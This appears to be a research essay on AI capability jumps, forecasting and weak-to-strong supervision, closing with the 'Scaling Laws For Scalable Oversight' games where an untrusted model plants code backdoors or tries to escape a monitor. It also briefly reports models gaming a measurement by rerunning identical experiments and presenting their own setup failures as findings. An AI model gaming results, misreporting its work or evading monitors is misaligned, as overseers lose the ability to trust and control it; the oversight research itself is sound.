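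It has become hard to defend the view that sudden jumps are always real, or that they never are. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that whether a jump is real depends on the task and on how the model learned it. Krakauer and colleagues (2025) argue that no curve of test scores can show whether an ability is emergent. They would call it emergent only if researchers could find a new and simpler mechanism inside the network that explains it. Nobody has looked for such a mechanism for most of the 137 abilities in the 2022 list.

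### How well people can predict averages

Stepwise supervision depends more on whether developers can predict a jump than on whether the jump is "real". Shah and colleagues reviewed the evidence on predictability in 2025. Owen (2024) extrapolated scores that combine many tasks, such as overall results on MMLU or BIG-Bench, over a tenfold increase in training computation with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within 1 point from models trained with a twentieth of the computation. Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that one underlying factor, which looks like general competence, rose smoothly across a 100,000-fold range of computation.

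An error of 20 percentage points is large compared with recent steps. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a model that scores 70% instead of the expected 50% is 4 ECI points better than expected, which is twice the median step between record holders. Forecasts over the smaller increases typical of new models should be more accurate.

Results on single tasks are often unpredictable, but very large jumps are rare. On most tasks with reported emergence, the jump was no more than 50 points. Shah and colleagues searched for cases of a model going from chance to over 90% and found only a few. The two they describe are GPT-3 on a set of arithmetic word problems and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, a task its designers had chosen because larger models did worse on it. Both jumps came with roughly ten times the training computation or more, so they don't show what happens between closely spaced models.

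On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, OpenAI's score rose from under 8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to at least 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra, a jump that almost belongs on that list. Claude Opus 5 had already scored between the two, so people who followed the whole industry had some warning that they could not have got from OpenAI's models alone.

Shah and colleagues are most worried by the argument that future models might gain many new abilities together once they cross a threshold, such as being able to reason coherently for long enough. They still expect the effect to be small, because other technologies often have thresholds but rarely make large jumps. They also note that although written-out reasoning helped only above a certain scale, its average results improved smoothly with scale, and the threshold was the point where it overtook the older method. This reply works for averages, but for a single problem that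 nobody has solved, people care about the point where the new method overtakes the old one.

### From contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score, at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems ran for days. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Gemini Deep Think earned an official gold-medal score of 35 a year later. The system worked in ordinary language and within the students' time limit.

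Contest problems have known solutions, and a good student can solve one in an hour or two. By the summer of 2026, AI was making progress on problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes the two results that began this progress.

In August, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the interesting points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line. If it is true, mathematicians can say very precisely how the prime numbers are spread out. The model went through more than 600 initial ideas with the help of about 60 subagents, and proved that more than 66% of these zeros lie on the line. The previous record, from 2020, was about 42%.

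On September 8, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. About ten thousand agents, all running an internal model, produced the proof in 88 hours. OpenAI later said the same model had resolved more than 100 other open problems.

On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found together with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers and confirmed it the next day.

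The general indices show nothing comparable. At Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, the ECI record rises by about 4 points between August and November. In September, GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 4 points on the ECI. The two performed about equally well on Artificial Analysis's general index, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*.

The change barely showed up even in the mathematics tests. Astra's mathematics index was only 4 points above its general index, and its score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath was nearly perfect. OpenAI says the model had already helped solve open problems by then. When a model's score is already close to the maximum, the test can't show that it has progressed to problems without known answers.

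Averages can also hide changes in behavior. Artificial Analysis found that on factual questions it couldn't answer correctly, Astra gave a wrong answer 51% of the time, compared with 92% for Sol. Accuracy on the same test rose only modestly. People who rely on the model's answers would notice that difference more than a few points on an index.

### How a steady rise crosses a threshold

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the simplest way in which gradual progress can look sudden. Let z be a hidden level of skill that rises steadily with the logarithm of scale s, and let τ be the level that a task requires:

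$$z_s = a\log s + b, \qquad \text{success if } z_s > \tau$$

Skill rises steadily, but the recorded results are failure up to τ and success after it. Open problems fit this description unusually well because an almost complete proof, of the Riemann hypothesis for example, doesn't count as a proof. Famous problems are also selected for being just beyond what the best mathematicians can do, so a model slightly below that level solves almost none of them, and a small improvement may let it solve many. OpenAI's 100 further problems look more like the result of such an improvement than a lucky success.

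But a threshold alone would probably not have produced so much in three months. Suppose the chance of solving an open problem followed an S-curve with ARC-AGI's slope. The chance would rise from 11% for a model 10 ECI points below the problem's difficulty to 89% for a model 10 points above it. At 14 points a year, models would take about 17 months to cross that range.

The companies also changed how hard they tried. The agents in the Navier–Stokes run wrote about 130 billion tokens, roughly 4,000 times as many as the 31 million tokens of mathematics behind the August result on the zeros. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

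$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, ten attempts almost always fail, but 10,000 attempts succeed at least once 63% of the time. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so it is only an illustration for agents that share ideas. Making many attempts also helps only if there is a reliable way to recognize a successful one, which Lean provides in mathematics but most other fields lack. The results therefore look less sudden when measured against the computation spent than against time.

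The comparison with the indices is also unfair because unreleased models produced at least the August and September results, while the indices rank public models. People also contributed a good deal. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude supplied a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had also spent about a year working with Claude and OpenAI's Codex on how fluid equations break down. In mid-August, three weeks before OpenAI's announcement, they proved that two related systems of equations break down. Specialists who knew of that work had therefore seen an intermediate step.

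Some abilities seemed to arrive suddenly because people hadn't looked for them earlier. Gusev and Bernal Neira told groups of coding agents to make useful progress in several scientific fields and supplied no ideas of their own. Within weeks, the agents had produced more research than the two could review in months, and they found no major scientific errors in the part they had checked. Some of this research came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been publicly available for almost two months.

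Developers can look for an ability before it becomes reliable. The current model may already succeed once in a thousand attempts at something the next model will do reliably, so Shah and colleagues recommend larger tests and many more samples per question. This works only if someone has thought of the task and can recognize a success, and it gives no warning if the current model never succeeds.

### Best performance and consistent performance

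*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures the gap between succeeding at least once in many attempts and succeeding nearly every time, on tasks that people find easy. One success is enough for a mathematician who needs a correct proof, but most other work requires a model to succeed nearly every time. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

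The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They scored 100% when one success within a family of question variants was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies GPT-6.2 Astra as the most consistent model, at 92.4%, which means it fell short in about one family in 13.

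Part of the drop comes from multiplying probabilities, as in the ten-token example. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each of four questions correctly gets all four right only 89% of the time. The exam also exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

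The exam is more useful for comparing models with each other. Kelly and colleagues highlight twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including small, fast ones. All twelve scored between 98.5% and 100% when one success was enough, but their scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently. Two of these models could therefore be less than 2 percentage points apart on the first measure and more than 70 apart on the second.

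Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. The training behind most of the progress since 2024 seems to do little to fix this weakness.

Models are also inconsistent on text alone. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on reworded versions of the same questions. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the median model answered 94% correctly in the original wording, but it failed at least one rewording of 18% of those problems. It also solved at least one rewording of 64% of the problems it had originally failed. A developer who tests a new model for a dangerous ability with only one version of each question could easily conclude that the model lacks the ability when it has it.

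## How did experts judge the steps, and did they foresee them?

Experts have often judged a step to be much smaller or larger than it is on the indices, usually because they compared the new model with a different predecessor or held it to a different standard. Their forecasts have been too high in some cases and too low in others.

### The reception of GPT-5

Much of the press took GPT-5, released in August 2025, as a sign that AI progress was stalling. *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, collects examples. *New Scientist* wrote that the model's modest gains suggested a slowdown, the *New Yorker* asked "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall.

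*Obsolete* replies that GPT-5 should be compared with GPT-4, but that people were comparing it with rival models a few months old, while they remembered GPT-4 as an improvement on much older technology. Scores from Ho and colleagues show how much the choice of comparison matters. The third column below converts each step into months of progress at the frontier's average pace of 0.55 units a year.

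| GPT-5 compared with | Step in capability units | Months of average progress | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.05 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.88 | 19 | 15 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 0.37 | 8 | 8 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 0.14 | 3 | 4 |

GPT-5 was an ordinary step for people who already used o3, though slightly small for the time it took. The step was six times as large for people who had only used GPT-4o. o3 had already covered 87% of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but few people would recognize it as GPT-5's forerunner from the name OpenAI gave it. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford called the release a small step for intelligence and a giant leap for normal people, which fits these numbers well.

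Some of the critics' evidence came from tests that left little room for higher scores. When Obsolete asked the *New Scientist* writer which benchmarks showed a slowdown, the writer named MMLU and the programming test HumanEval. MMLU had little room left after GPT-4. On HumanEval, scores rose from 0% for GPT-3 to 67% for GPT-4 and 93.4% for GPT-5. SWE-bench Verified still had room for improvement, and scores there rose from 2.8% for GPT-4 Turbo to 65% for GPT-5.

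Obsolete concedes that time horizons suggest a relative slowdown, since they grew about 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But the difference is small, and the second period was five months shorter.

Expectations also affected how people judged the release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said beforehand that the model scared him. Similarly, Wildeford recalls that o3's benchmark results shocked people when OpenAI demonstrated it in December 2024, and that its release months later seemed underwhelming.

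Two days after the release, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that "The Doomer narratives were wrong." OpenAI has long argued that releasing steadily better models gives society time to adapt. Obsolete suggests that this approach can backfire, because GPT-4 shocked the public but people now dismiss each new improvement.

No stall followed. The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) kept rising at least as fast as before.

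Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gave a more careful assessment that August, describing faster progress without very large jumps. Greenblatt put the pace at about 50% above the historical rate and thought much of the gain could have been a single bump when o3 came out. Greenblatt had thought even faster progress quite plausible, so was mildly disappointed by the year, and lowered the estimated chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%.

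In a reply on Redwood Research's blog, Greenblatt explained that this update came mostly from the year as a whole and that GPT-5 only prompted the write-up. A commenter there suggested that OpenAI may have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model it could, and may have kept working on better ones. If so, GPT-5 was a poor guide to what the company could build.

### Forecasts and outcomes

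The table compares six forecasts with what happened. The first is a mechanical extrapolation that anyone could have made from the scores available at the start of September 2024.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines through the records up to September 2024 | 2.0 to 2.3 capability units in August 2025 | 2.65 | Too low |
| Greenblatt, before August 2025 | An 8-hour time horizon by August 2025 was plausible | A little over 2 hours | Too high |
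| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Horizons double about every 170 days | About every 110 days | Too slow |
| Ho and colleagues, October 2025 | An ECI record of about 166 in October 2026 | 166 or slightly more | Close |
| Cotra, January 2026 | A 24-hour horizon at the end of 2026 | 27 hours by November, on new tasks | Close, but perhaps too low |
| Cotra, March 2026 | More than 100 hours at the end of 2026 | 27 hours by November, on new tasks | Probably too high |

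For the first forecast, the lower figure comes from a line through GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 1.60 and 1.81 units. The higher figure comes from a steeper line that starts at Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. Neither figure is close to GPT-5's 2.65. o1-mini, released that same September, scored 2.16, which the flatter line would not have reached until the second half of 2026. A longer history or a curved line would have given different figures, but a forecaster had no good reason to expect reasoning models to change the pace at that point.

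A year later, with reasoning models in the data, the same simple method worked. Ho and colleagues extended a pace of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. One of their units equals about 24 ECI points, so starting from GPT-5's 150 points, their pace implied a record of about 166 by late October 2026, with a range of 163 to 169. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166 points on October 23, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Ho and colleagues called their extrapolation naive because it ignores whatever drives the trend.

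Ajeya Cotra's forecasts are the most instructive because she made the second only seven weeks after the first. On January 14, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress might have sped up, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40.

Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra didn't take that number literally, given its enormous error bars, but other evidence also suggested a long horizon. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also written a C compiler and ported a large game, projects that would take a person weeks or months. On March 5, Cotra raised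 the forecast to more than 100 hours and wondered whether METR could build tasks long enough to check it.

METR did build longer tasks, and its figure of up to 27 hours is very close to the January median. But the January forecast may have been right partly by luck, because it probably got the pace wrong. Reaching 24 hours by the end of December only required horizons to double about every six months from Opus 4.5's level. If they doubled every 3.6 months, which is METR's current estimate, they would reach about 62 hours. The same pace takes Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 96, almost exactly the March forecast. So a forecaster who knew the pace in advance would still have overshot METR's figure, probably because the new tasks are harder for AI.

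Of the six forecasts, two were too high, two were too low and two were close. Both of the high forecasts came after a recent surprise. Greenblatt was reasoning from the first large gains from reinforcement learning, and Cotra from Opus 4.6. The two low forecasts extrapolated from earlier, slower progress. Forecasters may give the latest few months too much weight after a surprise and too little before one, but six forecasts can't establish this. The sample is also biased, because people are more likely to write about a forecast when it has gone wrong.

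### What people found when they used the models

Anthropic needed to know whether Claude Mythos Preview could replace its researchers, because that would have crossed a threshold in its safety policy. In April 2026, it reported a survey of 18 people at the company. One thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four thought it had a 50% chance of qualifying after three more months of work on its scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its work.

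Respondents who listed the model's weaknesses mentioned managing ambiguous tasks over a week, understanding the organization's priorities, taste, checking its own work and following instructions. The company suspects that discussing the answers with respondents would have left fewer optimistic ones, as it did with the previous model, but nobody did so this time. Such a follow-up is reassuring only if the company questions the pessimists as closely as the optimists. With 18 answers, the survey mainly shows that informed people who used the same model every day disagreed about it.

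Anthropic's automated tests rated Mythos Preview more favorably than its staff did. The model passed two of three research tasks with thresholds set at 40 hours of human work, or one working week, the same task length at which staff found it inadequate. However, the tests had well-defined goals and a score to optimize. In everyday work, the model once finished optimizing a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a better measurement by luck. Another user asked it twice to check the facts in a tutorial it had written and still found errors afterwards.

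A model can fall well short of a junior colleague and still be far better than its predecessor. Outside researchers gave Opus 4.6 and its successor, Mythos Preview, an unpublished machine-learning task that depended on five key insights. Opus 4.6 found two and Mythos Preview found four. The researchers thought finding four would take an experienced engineer between several days and a week. They called Mythos Preview a significant step up in usefulness for real research, but noted that the task was unusually easy to check.

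Epoch AI has run the most direct test of this kind, using its own work. The test began earlier in 2026 with a small published trial, in which the researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks from that work and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get the best AI agents to do it. The agents failed all three, and Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported a larger version in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. They graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a human employee, so a score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

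Hong and colleagues regard 65% as a failure, since they would have rejected or sent back all of that work. It also doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to success, because the models may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 designed a graphic too cluttered to read easily, even though it had been given many examples of Epoch's style.

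In November, Hong reported how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models did on a test of Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. Yet the frontier rises steadily on the ECI, an index Epoch also publishes, and Fable 5.2 and Astra had the highest ECI scores of any models.

### Why users and indices disagree

The two results are compatible because the index rises with every improvement, while an employer cares about the point where nobody has to fix the work. Until models reach that point, each step improves the output, but a person still has to check all of it. Epoch has seen this point reached on one task. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch's researchers removed that task from the test and partly automated it in their daily work. Someone whose whole job was making basic charts would have seen little change for years and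 then a very large one. Removing solved tasks also keeps the average score down, so the test will tend to understate progress between rounds.

The Remote Labor Index has a similar all-or-nothing standard. Human judges decide whether an AI agent's work on a real freelance project is at least as good as a paid professional's. According to a reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' post, the best agent in one set of results succeeded on 2.5% of 240 projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%. Nearly all of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 therefore doesn't show up on this measure, because it happened well below the professional standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models complete substantially more projects than their predecessors.

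Even that may exaggerate how close the models are to doing a whole job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this index and two others built from professional work. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but find the tasks too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI can automate a profession from end to end. Real jobs require people to work out what the task is, which benchmark designers usually do in advance.

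How large a step feels also depends on how hard the user's problems are. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 is no better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but is worth having for very long, complex or difficult tasks. People with easy questions stopped being able to notice progress some time ago.

Specialists can disagree about the size of a step because each sees progress mainly in their own field, while a general index averages across fields. Lee found, for example, that GPT-6 Astra led the general index but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. A mathematician and a programmer could have disagreed about whether the frontier had moved that month, and both would have been right about their own work.

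### Patel, Erdil and what the steps imply

Expert opinion can also change a lot when the indices barely change. In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that companies were slow to adopt AI because it was hard to get normal, humanlike labor out of the models, not because management was stodgy. He attributed this difficulty in large part to the models' failure to keep learning on the job. Earlier in 2026, he would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away.

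By November 13, about three months later, this view had changed. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

Mathematics was a major reason. Patel argues that AI's recent successes there came from persistence and from connecting ideas in distant fields, and that AI research rewards the same strengths. Settling a long list of conjectures is of limited use to mathematicians, who want understanding, but the equivalent in AI research would be enormously valuable to AI companies, which mostly want a training recipe that works and don't much care why. Among the signs that this has started, Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August,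 up from less than 1% in February.

The argument depends on how much of AI research is a search for something a computer can check. METR's researchers found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and Epoch's staff saw a model mistake its own setup error for a discovery. A computer can't check that kind of work the way it can check a proof. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a famous problem without those abilities.

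*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) responds to a reader who uses AI at work every day and objected that "this is not what I am seeing at all." Patel largely accepts the observation, and has argued for a year and a half that weak learning limits what the models can do in a job. Patel says it would be totally wrong to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work. The forecast is that AI will automate AI research first and other jobs afterwards.

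Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has seen the same results but expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published on November 27, Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI will set off an explosive improvement in AI software within three years. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50% and thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

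Erdil and Kokotajlo barely argue about how large the past steps were. They disagree about whether better AI, working with a fixed stock of computers and a roughly fixed amount of data, can keep finding improvements over many orders of magnitude before the gains run out. In the growth model from the first section, the question is whether λ is larger than β, which no benchmark measures directly. Erdil considers the evidence too thin for high confidence, but still expects the next year of steps to bring AI that can beat any game sold on Steam (the largest online store for computer games) and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

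## How well does a weaker model supervise a stronger one as the gap grows?

Supervision usually gets worse as the gap between the two models widens, but the task matters at least as much as the gap. A very weak supervisor can do fairly well on some tasks, while on others even one slightly weaker than the model it supervises does badly. Weaker models supervise poorly, for example, when the task is predicting which of two answers people will prefer, which is close to the job that stepwise supervision gives to a trusted model.

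### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Nobody can yet run the experiment we really want, in which people train a model that is much more capable than they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran a substitute at OpenAI, with a small model in place of the people. For each task, they did the following:

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the supervisor, on correct answers and had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
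2. They fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, meaning what the larger model can do with perfect supervision.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap. Later work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses the same steps and measure.

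The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. At roughly 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in computation, that is a gap of about 63 points, nearly twice the total rise in the record since GPT-4. A typical two-point step between record holders corresponds to only 1.7 times the computation, and a whole generation to between 60 and 500 times. The results at small gaps are therefore the most relevant to successive releases.

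| Task | Share of the gap recovered | What happens as the gap grows |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or ethics | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | A weaker supervisor lowers the share, but a stronger student raises it |
| Chess puzzles | Over 40% at small gaps | Falls to nearly zero with the weakest supervisors |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | Usually about 10% | Almost never above 20%, even at fairly small gaps |

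Students nearly always beat their supervisors, which is surprising because they were trained to copy the supervisors' labels, including the mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model already knows how to do much of the task from pretraining, and mainly learns from the labels which task to do. Consistent with this, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did.

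The preference task is the most worrying one for stepwise supervision. Companies train reward models on this task and use them to score a new model's answers during reinforcement learning from human feedback. If a student recovers only 10% of the gap even when its supervisor is slightly weaker, small steps limit the performance lost at each step, but the supervision is still poor.

At large gaps, longer training could also make the student worse. On the preference task, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had finished one pass through the training data, because the student was learning the supervisor's mistakes. At small gaps, accuracy typically kept rising. Stopping when accuracy peaked recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak requires the correct answers, which a real supervisor wouldn't have. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong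 Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that the supervisor has to be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student shouldn't train on its labels for too long.

Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. On the language tasks, with the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. It is also an odd remedy for a safety problem, because it favors the stronger model's predictions over its supervisor's, and we supervise a new model because we don't know whether to trust it.

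The experiment may make supervision look easier than it will be. The models' pretraining data contained plenty of human work on tasks like these, so the students had already seen good performance. Such examples may not exist for abilities beyond any human's. Future models may also be very good at predicting what a person would say, so they would more easily learn human mistakes along with the task.

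Image recognition showed the same decline as the chess puzzles. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) used versions of AlexNet, an old image network, from several stages of training to supervise a much stronger student whose ceiling was 0.74. The student recovered a substantial share of the gap when the supervisor was close to that ceiling, and steadily less as the supervisor got worse.

### Passing supervision through intermediate models

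Burns and colleagues also tested a small version of the chain. They put two intermediate-sized models between the supervisor and the largest student, and each newly trained model labeled the data for the next. On chess puzzles this clearly helped, especially with the largest students. Accuracy kept rising as the gap grew, whereas it had leveled off under direct supervision. In preliminary trials on the language tasks the chain helped only a little, and on the preference task it didn't help at all.

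Their explanation is that intermediate models help where the share recovered falls as the gap grows, as it does in chess. On the preference task, the share is about the same at every gap, so there is less reason to take small steps.

But simple arithmetic suggests that a chain should help even then. Suppose a supervisor scores 40%, three successively larger models have ceilings of 50%, 60% and 70%, and every student recovers 10% of the gap between its supervisor's score and its own ceiling. Direct supervision of the largest model gives 43%. With the chain, the three students score 41%, 42.9% and 45.6%, so the total improvement is nearly twice as large, though still small. If the real chain gave no improvement, the later links probably recovered less than the first, possibly because the first supervisor had learned from correct answers while the later ones had learned from flawed labels.

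The effective gap between supervisor and student can grow even when the models are evenly spaced, because a model that learned from a weak supervisor doesn't use all of its ability when it supervises the next one. In the same example, the ceilings are 10 points apart, but by the last link a supervisor that scores 42.9% is training a model that could score 70%.

### Supervision as a contest

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies supervision as a game between a trusted model, called the Guard, and a stronger, untrusted model, called Houdini. Houdini tries to win, whereas the students in the experiments above did not try to fool anyone.

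Engels and colleagues used Chatbot Arena ratings, which are based on users' votes, as a measure of general ability for 14 models. The ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377. The models played each other in four games, and in each game a model got one Elo rating for its play as Guard and another for its play as Houdini. They plotted these Elo ratings against general ability. They expected each curve to be flat for models too weak to play at all, then rise in a straight line, and flatten again once models played perfectly.

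| Game | The Guard's job | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find the killer among them | Guards improve faster than Houdinis | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector looks for a hidden malicious change in a program | Houdinis improve faster than Guards | 10.0% |
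| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Monitors improve, escaping AIs hardly do | 9.4% |

A Debate judge who flips a coin is right 50% of the time, while a player acting at random in the other games almost never wins, so Debate's much better figure is not directly comparable with the others. The Debate result also depended on the questions. On three of the four question sets, judges got better with general ability, and on the fourth neither side changed much.

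In Backdoor Code, Houdini had to change a program so that it still passed its normal tests but gave a wrong answer to one secret input. Stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect than weaker models' were. This is mildly reassuring, although the backdoors were simple and often obvious to a human reader, while real attacks can spread across several files.

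The success rates at a gap of 400 are extrapolations, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. The figures also assume that supervision passes through the best number of intermediate models, but Engels and colleagues tested only one model supervising another and calculated how a chain would do. The study's adversarial models were following instructions, so they may be a poor guide to what a model with its own reasons to deceive would do.

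### How many steps are best

The calculation is worth following, because it contradicts the natural assumption that smaller steps are always safer. Let G be the rating gap between the first supervisor and the final model, and divide it into n equal steps. Let A be the Guard's built-in advantage, meaning its rating lead in the game over a Houdini of equal general ability. In the simplest case, where one point of general ability adds one point to both players' ratings in the game, the formula of Engels and colleagues becomes

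$$P(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(G/n - A)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

The expression in parentheses gives the Guard's chance of winning one link, and the exponent n is there because the Guard has to win every link. For a total gap of 400 points, the formula gives these chances of success:

| Guard's advantage at equal ability | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (beats an equal 50% of the time) | 9% | 6% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
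| 400 points (91%) | 50% | 58% | 52% | 31% |
| 800 points (99%) | 91% | 94% | 93% | 88% |

Adding steps makes each link safer but also adds another link that can fail. If the Guard has no advantage, even a link between equals is a coin flip, so one step is best and the chance is poor anyway. If its advantage is very large, each link fails with a probability of about 10^((G/n − A)/400). The total risk is then n times that, and is smallest when

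$$n = \frac{G \ln 10}{400}$$

The best step is therefore about 174 points, or one unit of log-odds. Much smaller steps increase the total risk in this model.

In the real games, the Guard's and Houdini's ratings rise at different rates as general ability increases. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the Guard's rises faster, and the best number of steps grows with the gap. In Backdoor Code, Houdini's rises faster, so each later step favors Houdini more. Two steps are therefore best for medium gaps, and one step is best for larger ones.

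The built-in advantage matters more than the number of steps. Raising the advantage from zero to 800 points increases the chance of success from 9% to over 90%, while the best choice of n adds at most 8 percentage points in any row of the table. So better methods of supervision, such as access to a model's internal workings or tests it can't recognize, could help more than smaller steps.

The penalty for small steps depends on the assumption that the links fail independently. If two successive models are almost identical, approving the second after correctly approving the first is probably not an independent risk. But if the two models also share blind spots, an error in one link makes the same error in the next more likely. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that such dependencies could make the total risk higher or lower than they calculate.

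### Where real models fall on the curve

We can try placing recent flagship models on this curve. On November 22, 2026, the voting site, now called Arena (2026), rated Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,503, Opus 4.7 at 1,501 and Claude Fable 5 at 1,504. The table gives the older model's chance of winning one link against the newer one, assuming neither has a built-in advantage and one point of general ability adds one point to each player's rating in the game.

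For comparison, the last two columns use ECI points instead. They assume that a lead in ECI points changes the odds of winning as much as it changes the odds of a correct answer on a benchmark. One column uses WeirdML, where each point changes the odds less, and the other uses ARC-AGI, where each point changes them more.

| Supervisor and supervised model | Arena gap | Chance from Arena | ECI gap | Chance with WeirdML's slope | Chance with ARC-AGI's slope |
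|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | −2 | 50.3% | 1.0 | 48% | 45% |
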